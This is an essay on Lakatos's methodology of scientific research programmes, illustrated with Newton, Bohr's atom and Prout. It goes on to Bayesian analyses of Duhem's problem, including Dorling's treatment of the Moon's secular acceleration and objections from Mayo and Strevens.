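Šešelja and Straßer used standards that Lakatos had worked out around 1970 to judge that the bacterial theory of ulcers was worth pursuing in the 1950s. Lakatos agreed with Popper that scientists can have good reasons for rejecting a theory, but he also accepted Kuhn's evidence that they seldom reject one just because a prediction has failed. To reconcile these views, he stopped judging theories one at a time and asked how a series of related theories develops.

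### Refutation without rejection

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, accused naive falsificationists of confusing refutation with rejection. A refutation alone does not solve Duhem's problem of deciding which assumption is at fault. Kepler's ellipses contradicted Descartes's theory that whirlpools of fluid carry the planets around the Sun, but astronomers gave up that theory only when they had Newton's.

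Lakatos imagined astronomers using the radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in England to track bodies in orbit around a distant radio star. The positions they measure differ from those predicted by the theory of gravitation, but the measurements depend on a theory of radio waves. The astronomers can take the theory of radio waves for granted and conclude that the measurements refute the theory of gravitation, or take gravitation for granted and conclude that they refute the theory of radio waves.

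Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, a collection of his papers published after his death, proposes a different definition of falsification. He called the resulting view sophisticated falsificationism. A theory T counts as falsified only if someone has proposed another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

1. T′ predicts novel facts, which T makes improbable or rules out.
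2. T′ explains everything that T had successfully explained.
3. Observation or experiment has confirmed some of the novel predictions.

By Lakatos's definition, no experiment can falsify a theory on its own, because falsification also requires a better theory. Einstein's theory of gravity falsified Newton's because it accounted for the successes of Newton's theory and also predicted the bending of starlight, which astronomers then observed. The theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, on which energy is conserved only on average, also made new predictions, but they failed, so it did not falsify any other theory.

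The definition also offers a way to deal with Duhem's problem. When a prediction fails, scientists can try replacing any of its premises without first deciding which one is to blame, and they discard a premise once a replacement leads to new, confirmed predictions. They replaced the list of planets in the case of Uranus and the law of gravitation in the case of Mercury. Lakatos admitted that this is slower than naive falsification but thought it might be safer.

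The definition is too broad, because someone could add an unrelated truth to Newton's theory, say about the melting point of a new alloy, and the combination would predict more than the original did. To exclude such cases, Lakatos required successive theories to be connected by more than the word "and". He called such a connected series a research programme.

### The parts of a research programme

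The hard core of Newton's programme consists of his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt around it consists of auxiliary assumptions about, for example, the number and shapes of the planets and the refraction of light in the atmosphere. Each programme also has two heuristics, or guides to solving problems. The negative heuristic is a rule against aiming refutations at the hard core, so scientists change the belt when a prediction fails. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for improving the belt.

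Lakatos illustrated the positive heuristic with the order in which Newton built his models of the solar system. Newton began with one planet, treated as a point, circling a fixed Sun. His third law ruled this out, since the planet must pull on the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls on it, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored the forces between them. Next he replaced the points with solid balls, made the balls spin and wobble, and finally let the planets pull on one another. In Lakatos's account, Newton started to worry about how well the model fitted the observations only after he had taken these steps.

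Newton knew that the early models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so an astronomer who refuted one would have told him nothing useful. This is why Lakatos thought scientists with a good plan can ignore many anomalies for a time, and why he found their hardest problems are often mathematical.

A change to the belt is theoretically progressive if it predicts something the old version did not, and empirically progressive if some of these new predictions are confirmed. Lakatos demanded theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only now and then, since a good programme may go through a run of failures. A programme degenerates when its supporters only explain facts that others have already found. Lakatos objected to ad hoc changes, which predict nothing new, to changes whose new predictions all fail, and to changes that happen to predict something new but have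 no connection with the programme's plan.

The negative heuristic is the least convincing part of the account. Lakatos wrote that scientists make the hard core irrefutable by a decision about method. According to Leslie Allan's *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal* (2016), the philosopher Alan Musgrave, Lakatos's co-editor, objected that Newton's followers had made no such decision. The proposals of Clairaut and Hall support this objection, since both men suggested changing the law of gravitation while working within Newton's programme. Le Verrier did protect the law, but on the grounds that earlier doubts about it had always proved mistaken, a judgement about evidence that more evidence could have changed.

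### Bohr's atom

In Rutherford's model of 1911, electrons circle a small, heavy nucleus. According to the electrodynamics of James Clerk Maxwell and Lorentz, a circling charge loses energy as radiation, so the electrons should spiral into the nucleus almost at once. Both theories had good evidence behind them, but together they implied that stable atoms could not exist.

In 1913 Bohr simply assumed that an electron can circle the nucleus without radiating, provided that its angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. The atom emits light only when an electron drops from one permitted orbit to a lower one. If the drop releases energy E, the light has the frequency E/h. For an atom with a single electron, these assumptions give the wavelengths λ of the emitted light:

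1/λ = RZ²(1/m² − 1/n²).

Here Z is the charge of the nucleus, which is 1 for hydrogen and 2 for helium, and m and n are whole numbers, with n larger than m. R is the Rydberg constant, which Bohr could calculate from the electron's mass and charge, Planck's constant and the speed of light.

For hydrogen, setting m at 2 gives the series of lines that Johann Balmer had described by a formula in 1885, and setting it at 3 gives the series that Friedrich Paschen had found in 1908. The theory also predicted series for 1, 4 and 5, and Lakatos credits their discovery to Theodore Lyman in 1914, Frederick Brackett in 1922 and August Pfund in 1924.

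Bohr's theory remained inconsistent despite its success. He took the electrical attraction between electron and nucleus from standard electrodynamics, but denied the radiation that the same theory required. Popper had argued that an inconsistent theory is useless, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lakatos's defence of Bohr therefore needs a logic in which this principle fails. A simpler reply is that Bohr never combined the conflicting premises in one derivation. He used the older physics to calculate the orbits and his own postulates to account for the light.

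Lakatos contrasted two mistaken attitudes to such a programme. Planck spent about a decade trying to fit the quantum into classical physics and made no headway. Some of Bohr's later followers instead treated inconsistency as a permanent feature of physics. Lakatos thought that scientists should develop the promising new programme while still regarding the inconsistency as a problem to solve.

Bohr's theory faced a more specific difficulty. In 1896 the American astronomer Edward Pickering found an unfamiliar series of lines in the spectrum of the star Zeta Puppis. In 1912 Alfred Fowler, a London spectroscopist, reported producing such lines in a tube that contained hydrogen and helium. Pickering's series converged on the same limit as Balmer's, so physicists attributed the lines to hydrogen. But one of Fowler's lines, at 4,686 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), fits the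 hydrogen formula only if m is 1½ and n is 2, and Bohr's theory allowed only whole numbers.

Bohr argued that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. For these atoms Z² is 4, and

4R(1/3² − 1/4²) = R(1/1.5² − 1/2²).

If the line comes from helium rather than hydrogen, its formula needs only whole numbers instead of fractions. Bohr predicted that the line would also appear in a tube filled with helium and chlorine, without hydrogen. E. J. Evans confirmed this the same year.

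Fowler accepted that the lines belonged to helium but objected that their wavelengths were slightly wrong. If the constant for helium were exactly four times the measured one for hydrogen, the wavelength of the 4,686 line would have been about 1.9 ångströms longer than it was. The difference was only 0.04 per cent, but spectroscopists could measure wavelengths much more precisely than that.

Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed to keep the calculation simple. In fact the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of gravity. The usual way to allow for this is to replace the electron's mass, mₑ, with the reduced mass

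mₑ/(1 + mₑ/M),

where M is the mass of the nucleus. R is proportional to this quantity. A hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus 7,294 times, so the helium nucleus moves less and its constant is slightly larger. The ratio of the two constants becomes

4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.0016.

The correction removed the discrepancy, and Fowler conceded the point and soon joined Bohr's programme.

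Bohr made this change to answer an objection, and it did, but it was not ad hoc, because he could not choose the size of the correction. The size followed from the masses of the particles and the mechanics he was already using, and if it had come out at 4.01, his theory would have fitted the measurements less well than before. Newton had made the same correction in his second model of the solar system, long before it was needed to explain spectra. The correction also implied a slightly different constant for each nuclear mass. In 1931 Harold Urey and his colleagues used this to discover heavy hydrogen, whose lines lie just beside those of ordinary hydrogen.

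Physicists working in the same programme later made a real ad hoc change. Bohr's theory implied that the energy of a rotating two-atom molecule is proportional to m², where m is a whole number. The measured spectra disagreed, so physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1). This fitted the spectra, but nothing in the theory explained it. Lakatos treated the change as one sign that the programme was degenerating by the mid-1920s. Its rival, wave mechanics, accounted for such rules and also led to the discovery that electrons scatter from crystals as waves do.

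### What makes a prediction novel

Progress in Lakatos's sense depends on novel predictions, and he first took "novel" to mean previously unknown or unexpected. By that definition, two of his own favourite examples did not count as progress. Balmer's formula was 28 years old when Bohr derived it, and astronomers had known about the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion for more than half a century when Einstein explained it.

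John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes had earlier objected to giving special credit for predictions. Mill could not see why a fact should support a theory more strongly because the theory came first. Keynes argued that the probability of a theory depends on the theory and the evidence, regardless of which came first.

At first Lakatos tried to save the definition by redescribing the facts. He argued that Balmer had found a pattern in spectral lines, whereas Bohr had predicted a pattern in the atom's energy levels, which was new. But such redescription could make almost any old fact new. In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a better solution, which counts a fact as novel for a theory if it played no part in the theory's design, however long people have known it.

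The reason for the change is that a fact cannot test a theory adjusted to fit it. If an astronomer sets the speed of a circle in a model to match the observed motion of Mars, the model would have fit however the planet moved. If the motion instead follows from assumptions made for other purposes, the model could have failed, whether the motion was observed before or after the model was built.

Lakatos and Zahar applied this to Copernicus in a joint paper. The planets usually drift eastward against the stars but sometimes reverse for a while. In the Copernican system an outer planet appears to reverse when the Earth overtakes it. Suppose that such a planet takes T years to circle the Sun and reverses every t years. The Earth completes one turn a year and the planet 1/T of a turn, and the Earth must gain a whole turn between reversals, so

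1 − 1/T = 1/t.

Every outer planet must therefore reverse at intervals of more than a year. Mars does so about every 2.14 years, which gives it an orbital period of 1.88 years. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could match the same observations only because astronomers had set each planet's motions separately to fit them. These ancient facts supported Copernicus from the start under Zahar's definition, but under the original one the Copernican system had no confirmed novel prediction until telescopes revealed the phases of Venus in the next century.

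It is less certain how well the examples from physics fit Zahar's definition. Lakatos pointed out that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms are stable, and had not heard of Balmer's formula when he wrote the first version of his paper. But Bohr later recalled that everything became clear once he saw the formula, so it probably influenced the theory he published. Einstein used Mercury's perihelion to check his theory in 1913, although Lakatos held that it played no role in the design of general relativity.

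These difficulties shrink if we ask whether the author used the fact to set any quantity in the theory. Einstein's formula for Mercury contains no such quantity. The ratio of 4.0016 also passes this test, since Fowler's objection prompted Bohr's correction but did not supply its size. This reading also fits better with Lakatos's general view that a theory's scientific value has nothing to do with the mind that created it, because anyone can look for adjusted quantities in a published theory without knowing what its author was thinking.

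### Rivals and crucial experiments

A crucial experiment decides between two theories. Lakatos accepted that experiments often decide between successive versions of one programme, as Fowler's measurements decided between Bohr's model with a fixed nucleus and his model with a moving one. But he denied that an experiment can immediately overthrow a whole programme, because its supporters may still find a progressive way to explain the result.

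His main example was the search for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. In 1881 Michelson tried to decide between Augustin Fresnel's theory that the Earth moves through an ether at rest and George Stokes's theory that the Earth drags the nearby ether along with it. Michelson could not detect any motion through the ether and announced that the hypothesis of a stationary ether was wrong. Lorentz then showed that Michelson had expected an effect twice as large as Fresnel's theory predicted, so the experiment had not refuted the theory. He also found that Stokes's assumptions contradicted one another.

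Michelson and Morley repeated the experiment in 1887 and again found no motion through the ether. This time Michelson claimed only to have refuted Fresnel's explanation of the slight shift in the apparent positions of stars caused by the Earth's motion. He thought one might still find an ether wind on top of a mountain. Lorentz went on devising new versions of the ether theory. Lakatos argued that the experiment became known for disproving the ether only after Einstein's programme had overtaken Lorentz's.

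On this view an anomaly can have three outcomes, and scientists at the time may not know which to expect. They may solve it within the programme, as Le Verrier did with Uranus. Work in an independent field may explain it, as when astronomers traced the Moon's last deviations to irregularities in the Earth's rotation. Or a rival programme may explain it and so turn it into a refutation, as happened with Mercury's orbit. Lakatos therefore urged scientists to propose rivals early instead of waiting for a crisis. He also wanted them to shelter a new programme for a while, even if it had not yet caught up with an established one.

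Judging research programmes only in hindsight makes Lakatos's criteria less useful to working scientists. Lakatos wrote around 1970 that the verdict on Fermi's neutrino programme since 1950 was "still not crystal clear". By then Cowan and Reines had detected the neutrino, experimenters had confirmed that it was left-handed, and one theory covered every known weak process. If the criteria of progress could not yield a clear verdict in that case, they would hardly have helped a physicist in the early 1930s choose between Bohr's explanation of beta decay and Pauli's.

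### Does history refute naive falsificationism?

Lakatos used the history of science to argue against naive falsificationism as a theory of what is rational. The argument has three premises:

1. Naive falsificationism condemns decisions such as keeping Newton's theory despite Mercury's orbit, or developing Bohr's atom on inconsistent foundations.
2. These decisions belong to the best work in science.
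3. A theory of rationality that condemns much of the best science is mistaken.

Whether naive falsificationism condemns the decisions depends on what it forbids. If it only forbids scientists to believe a refuted theory, Bohr could have obeyed it and still published everything he did. Lakatos took it to forbid further work on the theory as well. He had some basis for this in Bohr's case, since Popper required every scientific theory to be consistent. Mercury is a weaker example. Lakatos stated that 85 years passed before astronomers treated the anomaly as a refutation, but there were only 56 years between Le Verrier's announcement of it in 1859 and Einstein's explanation in 1915. For much of that time, a falsificationist could also have said that no one had yet ruled out unseen matter near the Sun.

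Lakatos noted that scientists have agreed for two centuries about particular achievements, although they have never agreed on a general definition of science. But they call the work of Newton's followers and Bohr excellent partly because it succeeded. The astronomers who searched for Vulcan followed the same policy as those who found Neptune, but their search is not counted as a triumph. Keeping a refuted theory may be an unwise policy even if its most famous users were lucky. To judge the policy, one would also have to count the people who followed it and failed.

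The last premise treats the judgement of leading scientists as evidence about what is rational. Popper could hardly object, because he had started from the conviction that Newton's and Einstein's theories were great science and that astrology was not, but other people might. Allan asks why one should not test theories of rationality against the judgements of fundamentalist theologians instead. He answers that theory guided science to striking success in prediction and technology, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if scientists were generally irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the opposite worry, that a philosophy tested this way may end up approving whatever scientists do.

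Lakatos admitted that his own methodology fails the test in its strict form. Physicists gave up the symmetry between left and right almost as soon as experiments contradicted it in 1957, although he had said that experiments alone never have this effect. No account can count every good scientist as rational all the time. He therefore proposed a milder test, under which the better account is the one that counts more of the best science as rational and leads historians to discover unexpected facts.

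With this milder test the argument is fairly strong. Lakatos can explain why sensible physicists worked on Bohr's atom, whereas a naive falsificationist can only call their work a mistake that turned out well. But the argument is still about which account better describes good science. Popper offered his rules partly as a proposal, and they may be sound even if successful scientists have ignored them.

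### Rational reconstruction and its critics

Historians made the more basic complaint that the history in Lakatos's examples was not always accurate. In what he called rational reconstruction, he retold an episode as it would have gone if the scientists had acted rationally by the standards of his methodology. He noted in footnotes where his account departed from the facts.

In his main text, Lakatos says that Prout knew very well that there were many anomalies and blamed them on impure chemicals. But in a footnote he says that "Prout denied the existence of any anomalies" and claimed that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36. Lakatos also includes the electron's spin in Bohr's original plan, though he explains in a footnote that Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. He had gone further in an earlier work on mathematics, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made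 up a quotation from Galileo and added a note saying that he "was unable to trace" it.

Kuhn replied that a historian would not put a report he knew to be false into his narrative, let alone draw attention to it in a footnote. Another critic, Ernan McMullin, said that such an account might illuminate a methodology but certainly not real history.

Lakatos answered that nobody can write history without some theory of what matters in it. Someone who thinks that science advances by collecting facts will look for discoveries of fact, and a falsificationist will look for decisive experiments. He preferred to state his theory openly and mark where events departed from it. The historian can then look for psychological or social explanations of those departures. He also distinguished a programme from its founder's beliefs. Prout's followers developed an idea with consequences he never saw, and a historian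 can assess those consequences without asking what Prout thought.

This defence is reasonable when the question is logical, such as whether one version of a theory predicts more than another. It is much weaker when Lakatos uses history as evidence, because an invented Prout who knew about the anomalies and persisted cannot show that real scientists behave that way.

The practice also weakens the distinction between progress and patching. Lakatos counted a change as sound only if it fitted a plan the programme already had. If the historian may write electron spin into Bohr's plan after the event, almost any later success can look planned. Bohr's allowance for the moving nucleus does not depend on this kind of help, because the mechanics was in every textbook in 1913, but Prout's programme does. Lakatos states its hard core in one place as the claim that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen,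 and in another as the rule that pure elements have whole-number weights. Chemists could give up either claim and keep the other, so it matters which one they were protecting. Lakatos also says there was never a rational reason to eliminate the programme, which he credits with a "beautiful, progressive shift". Yet Marignac and Dumas had kept it going by shrinking the unit, and Lakatos himself says the decisive step came from a distant programme, the study of radioactivity.

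## Why probability can favour keeping a refuted theory

Lakatos's criteria apply to a research programme's whole record, while probability theory deals with the narrower question of how much one failure should lower confidence in a theory.

### Rejecting theories at the first failure

Suppose a true theory faces a series of independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refuting it, perhaps because of a faulty instrument or a false auxiliary assumption. The chance that it passes n tests is 0.95ⁿ. After 14 tests this is 0.488, so scientists who reject every theory at its first failure will have discarded just over half of the true ones. After 50 tests they will have discarded 92 per cent.

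More reliable tests only postpone the loss of true theories. With a 1 per cent chance of error, scientists would lose half of them after 69 tests of each. Repeating a failed test helps more. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of error and scientists reject a theory only when a second independent test also fails, the chance of a wrongful refutation drops to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and they would lose half after 277 tests. This is a good argument for Popper's demand that a contrary effect be reproducible, provided the second test does not share the first one's fault.

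Keeping every theory that fails a test would also be a mistake, because some of those theories are false. A failed test counts against a theory to the extent that a false theory was more likely to fail it than a true one.

### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule, which Zollman's simulated doctors used to revise their opinions, makes this comparison exact. Probabilities here are degrees of belief, from 0 to 1. The odds on a theory T are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If P(E|T) is the probability of a result E supposing that T is true, then

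odds on T after E = [P(E|T) / P(E|not T)] × odds on T before E.

Suppose a true theory fails a test 5 per cent of the time and a false one fails it 50 per cent of the time. A failure then divides the odds that the theory is true by ten. A theory with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9, which drop to 0.9, a probability of 0.47. A theory with a probability of 0.99 has odds of 99, which drop to 9.9, a probability of 0.91. After one failure, the first theory is slightly more likely to be false than true, but the second is still probably true. Another failure would lower the second theory's probability to about 0.5.

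This example treats the theory as if it were tested alone. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling addressed Duhem's problem by applying Bayes's rule to a theory and an auxiliary assumption together, using the Moon as his example.

### Laplace, Adams and the Moon's acceleration

In 1695 Edmond Halley compared ancient eclipses with modern observations and suspected that the Moon was gradually speeding up. Astronomers later estimated that this put the Moon ahead of its expected position by about 10″ times the square of the number of centuries. Over 20 centuries this comes to 4,000″, more than twice the Moon's apparent width.

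In the 1780s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used Newton's theory to explain why the Moon was speeding up in its orbit. The Sun's pull slightly weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon. The Earth's orbit is slowly becoming rounder, which reduces this effect, so the Moon moves closer to the Earth and circles it faster. The acceleration that Laplace calculated agreed closely with observation.

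In 1853 Adams, who had also calculated a position for Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's explanation. He called the explanation "essentially incomplete" in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion*. Laplace had assumed that the Sun's forward and backward pulls on the Moon along its orbit cancel out. They would if the Earth's orbit kept its shape, but the shape is changing, so the forces before and after each new moon differ slightly and a small effect remains.

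With m again standing for the month divided by the year, the first two terms of the acceleration are

- (3/2)m² − (2187/128)m⁴ in the older theory of Giovanni Plana, who had followed Laplace's method;
- (3/2)m² − (3771/64)m⁴ in Adams's.

Both are multiplied by about 1,270″. The first term gives 10.7″, from which the second subtracts 0.7″ in Plana's version and 2.3″ in Adams's, a difference of about 1.66″. Adams expected the complete correction to be close to this, but the later terms mattered, as they had for Clairaut. *On the value of the secular acceleration of the mean longitude* gives the eventual theoretical figure as 6.18″. The astronomer Peter Hansen had needed 12.8″ to fit the observations.

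French astronomers disputed Adams's result, but in 1862 the English mathematician Arthur Cayley used a new method in *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion* and obtained exactly the same terms. The astronomy writer Proctor later described the correction as "now universally admitted". With the correction, Newton's theory accounted for only about half of the acceleration. Krajnović (2020) points out in *John Couch Adams* that Adams offered no physical cause for the rest.

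In the 1860s Charles Delaunay in France and William Ferrel in the United States suggested that the tides slow the Earth's rotation, making the days longer. If astronomers measure time in these lengthening days, the Moon seems to speed up.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, calls the episode an almost perfect controlled experiment. Astronomers had the same observations throughout. They counted the acceleration as a triumph for Newton while Laplace's calculation stood, but treated the discrepancy as a minor embarrassment after Adams corrected the calculation. Dorling argues that this response was rational, even though it looks like bias.

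### Dorling's calculation

Let T be Newton's theory as applied to the Moon. Let A be the auxiliary assumption that nothing else, such as tidal friction, appreciably changes the Moon's apparent acceleration. Let E be the statement that this acceleration has the value astronomers observed. After Adams's correction, T and A together imply that E is false.

Dorling estimated that, before comparing theory with observation, a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6. He assumed the two were independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of each combination.

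Dorling then needed the probability of E in each case. It is zero if T and A are both true. If A is false, an unknown influence is at work, and neither Newton's theory nor its rivals can predict its size. He put the chance of an acceleration in the right direction and within 10 per cent of the right size at 1 in 20.

In the remaining case, Newton's theory is false and no outside influence is at work. Most rival theories of gravity could not explain the acceleration either, because their forces depended only on distance, and such forces produce no lasting acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce one, but it would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling therefore gave theories that would produce roughly the right effect only 2 per cent of the belief in rivals, and thought even this generous. Multiplying this by the same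 1 in 20 gives a probability of 0.001.

| Case | Probability before | Probability of E | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.02006 | 1 |

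Each entry in the last column is that case's product divided by the sum of the products. T is true only in the first two cases, so its probability is now 0.897, almost what it was before. A is true only in the first and third, so its probability has dropped from 0.6 to 0.003.

The figure of 1 in 20 does not affect this result, because it appears in every nonzero product and cancels out. It would have mattered if Laplace had been right, because T and A together would then have predicted E. The first product would have been 0.54 instead of 0, and the probability of T would have risen to 0.996. That success would have multiplied the odds on Newton's theory by about 30, whereas the failure reduced them by only 3 per cent. Astronomers who celebrated Laplace's result and were untroubled by Adams's correction could therefore have been following Bayes's rule both times.

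### Changing the numbers

Dorling's inputs are guesses about what people believed more than a century earlier, so it matters how far the answer depends on them. Let r be the share of the belief in rivals that goes to theories able to explain the result while A is true. In Dorling's example r is 0.02. The failure then multiplies

- the odds on T by 1/(1 + r × odds on A);
- the odds on A by r × P(not T).

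The table shows what happens with other values.

| T before | A before | r | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

A failed prediction can count more heavily against the more probable premise. In the second row, the auxiliary assumption starts out much more probable than the theory, yet its probability collapses while the theory's barely changes. The same happens to a lesser degree when the auxiliary assumption is almost certain. If hardly any rival can explain the result, giving up the theory does not help, and the most likely explanation is some outside influence.

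The theory's probability falls further when r is 1, which means that the rivals predicted the result. With Dorling's original probabilities, the odds on the theory fall from 9 to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, a probability of 0.78. With an almost certain auxiliary assumption, the theory's probability drops to 0.08 instead of 0.75. This difference comes only from what the rivals predicted, since the theory's own prediction failed in the same way in both cases.

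Dorling uses this to explain why defending a theory can be reasonable in astronomy and unreasonable elsewhere. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. When they rose, his followers could blame an auxiliary assumption. But many rival theories had led people to expect the rise, and Marx's forecast of revolution required him to be nearly certain of his auxiliary assumptions. That puts his theory close to the last row of the table. Kaufmann's electron measurements were likewise a more serious problem for relativity than the Moon's motion was for Newton's theory, since Abraham's rival formula fit the data better.

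A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable. One of Dorling's examples is a 1915 experiment in which Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas looked for a slight twist in an iron rod when magnetized. They expected the twist because they thought that magnetism came from electric charges circulating inside atoms. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and no one could say why. The result could still make their theory more probable, because without circulating charges there was no reason to expect any twist.

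Suppose that the odds against an unknown disturbance were 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that the result was nearly certain if the theory was true and the disturbance was present, but had a 1 in 10,000 chance if the theory was false. The result would then raise the odds on the theory about tenfold. Physicists later traced the factor of two to the electron's spin, which was also why Schrödinger's first equation had failed. Most of iron's magnetism comes from spin, so the theory that gained support was only partly right.

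### Mayo's objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that such calculations do not solve Duhem's problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she compares them to homework exercises in which the student knows the answer and has to find probabilities that produce it. Someone who swapped the probabilities for T and A would blame Newton's theory and keep the auxiliary assumption, and this would also be consistent with Bayes's rule. In Mayo's view, the Bayesian replaces Duhem's question of which premise is false with the equally hard question of which probabilities are correct.

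Some of the probabilities are particularly hard to justify. Giving Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon considered it impossible to say how probable a result would be if one of those unknown theories were true, because that would require predicting the future of science. Dorling's 2 per cent is such a probability, and his conclusion depends on it more than on any other number.

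Another difficulty is that astronomers had known about the Moon's acceleration since the eighteenth century. By 1853 its probability was already 1, so under Bayes's rule it could not change the probability of any theory. Dorling therefore has to imagine what astronomers would have believed before they knew about it, which Mayo calls a make-believe calculation.

Mayo prefers to ask whether a claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed an error if there had been one. Nobody had severely tested the assumption that tidal friction was negligible, so the Moon's motion gave no grounds for condemning Newton's theory. But it did not show that the assumption was false either, because that required positive evidence that tidal friction was responsible. On Mayo's account, the evidence therefore did not justify Dorling's probability of 0.003 for the assumption.

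She supports this with the 1919 eclipse. One set of photographs disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. A detailed analysis of the plates counted, whereas his enthusiasm for Einstein's theory only made his opponents more suspicious.

Mayo is right that Dorling's calculation does not locate the error. Even if one accepts the figure of 0.003, it shows only that something outside the theory probably affected the Moon's apparent motion, and identifying the tides as the cause took separate work. The calculation also leaves out a premise that astronomers were arguing about in the 1850s, that Adams had done the mathematics correctly. Anyone who doubted this could blame the discrepancy on his mathematics.

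Mayo's charge that the numbers are chosen to fit is only partly justified. Dorling argues that astronomers' confidence in the auxiliary assumption could range from a little below 0.5 to about 0.99 without changing the general conclusion, and the table supports him as long as r stays small. Whether r is small depends on what the rival theories could explain, which people can argue about with evidence. Her method also gives less guidance before anyone has severely tested the auxiliary assumption, when scientists still have to decide what to work on.

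### Separating the failure from the rivals

Michael Strevens, also a Bayesian, argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that Dorling's approach begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. An observation can show that T and A are not both true, and it can also favour or count against either of them in other ways, for example because a rival predicted it. Duhem's problem concerns only the first effect, so Strevens isolated it by asking how probable T is if all one learns is that T and A are not both true.

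With Dorling's numbers, this means removing the first case, which had a probability of 0.54, and rescaling the other three in proportion. The probability of T becomes 0.36/0.46 = 0.78, the same as when the rivals predicted the result. By this measure, the failed prediction alone lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78, and the rivals' inability to explain the acceleration raises it back to 0.897.

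*The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares Dorling's and Strevens's treatments and prefers Dorling's. This seems correct for someone deciding whether to keep a theory, because ignoring what the rivals predicted would be unreasonable. Strevens's version shows more clearly what the failure itself contributes, but it still needs starting probabilities for T and A, so Mayo's objection still applies.

### Falsification as a comparison of models

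Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, reinterprets falsification in Bayesian terms. He treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as a single model, which scientists eliminate when it makes the data vastly less probable than some alternative does, even if the data do not strictly contradict it.

If a model contains adjustable quantities, its probability for the data is an average over all the values they might have had:

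P(D|M) = ∫ P(D|θ, M) p(θ|M) dθ,

where D is the data, M the model, θ the adjustable quantities and p(θ|M) how probable each value was beforehand. Suppose that one model must give the answer 43, while another can be adjusted to give any whole number from 1 to 100 with equal probability. Both can fit an observation of 43 perfectly, but the first gave it a probability of 1 and the second only 1/100. Averaging therefore penalizes ad hoc changes that add an adjustable quantity. It does not penalize Bohr's correction for the moving nucleus, whose size he could not choose.

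Costa recalculates the cases of Neptune and Mercury in this way. On his assumptions, the advance of Mercury's perihelion alone favours general relativity by a factor of about 400 over Newton's theory with an unseen mass near the Sun, because such a mass could have produced many other rates of advance. Including the failure to find the mass raises the factor to about 6 × 10¹⁷, but that figure is much less secure because it assumes that observers would have noticed a swarm or dust as easily as a planet.

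Costa also claims that his approach resolves Duhem's problem, since scientists never test a theory without its auxiliary assumptions. Comparing whole models shows which combination does best, but one may still want to know which part of a losing combination was false. Newton's theory without tidal friction does worse than Newton's theory with it, but this points to the auxiliary assumption as the false part only because someone has already proposed the model with tidal friction.

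### What this adds to Lakatos

Lakatos defined falsification so that no theory is falsified until there is a better one. Dorling's calculation gives a reason for this, with a slight correction. When a theory has no good rival, a failed prediction usually does lower its probability, but often by very little. The calculation also supports Musgrave's objection to the negative heuristic, since scientists can keep a hard core because it is highly probable, without deciding to make it irrefutable.

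Costa gives a numerical version of Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes, in which a change is progressive if it raises the average probability that the model gives to the data. This captures Lakatos's dislike of ad hoc changes but leaves out his demand that changes follow from the programme's plan. Scientists can use Bayes's rule to compare existing proposals, but not to come up with new ones.

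The philosopher Stephan Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. Lakatos had complained that probability theorists never produced a programme for reconstructing the history of science. Hartmann largely accepts this, but argues that Bayesianism is a progressive programme for studying scientific reasoning because it keeps solving new problems.

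One difficulty concerns evidence that scientists already have. Hartmann suggests that in such cases they learn whether a theory, or its best competitor, adequately explains the evidence. This fits the case of the Moon well, since Adams had discovered a fact about a calculation and no new fact about the sky.

Hartmann acknowledges that new theories are a harder problem. No astronomer in 1859 could have assigned a probability to general relativity, because nobody had conceived of it. Including it among "all other theories" does not help much, since that gives it no probability of its own.

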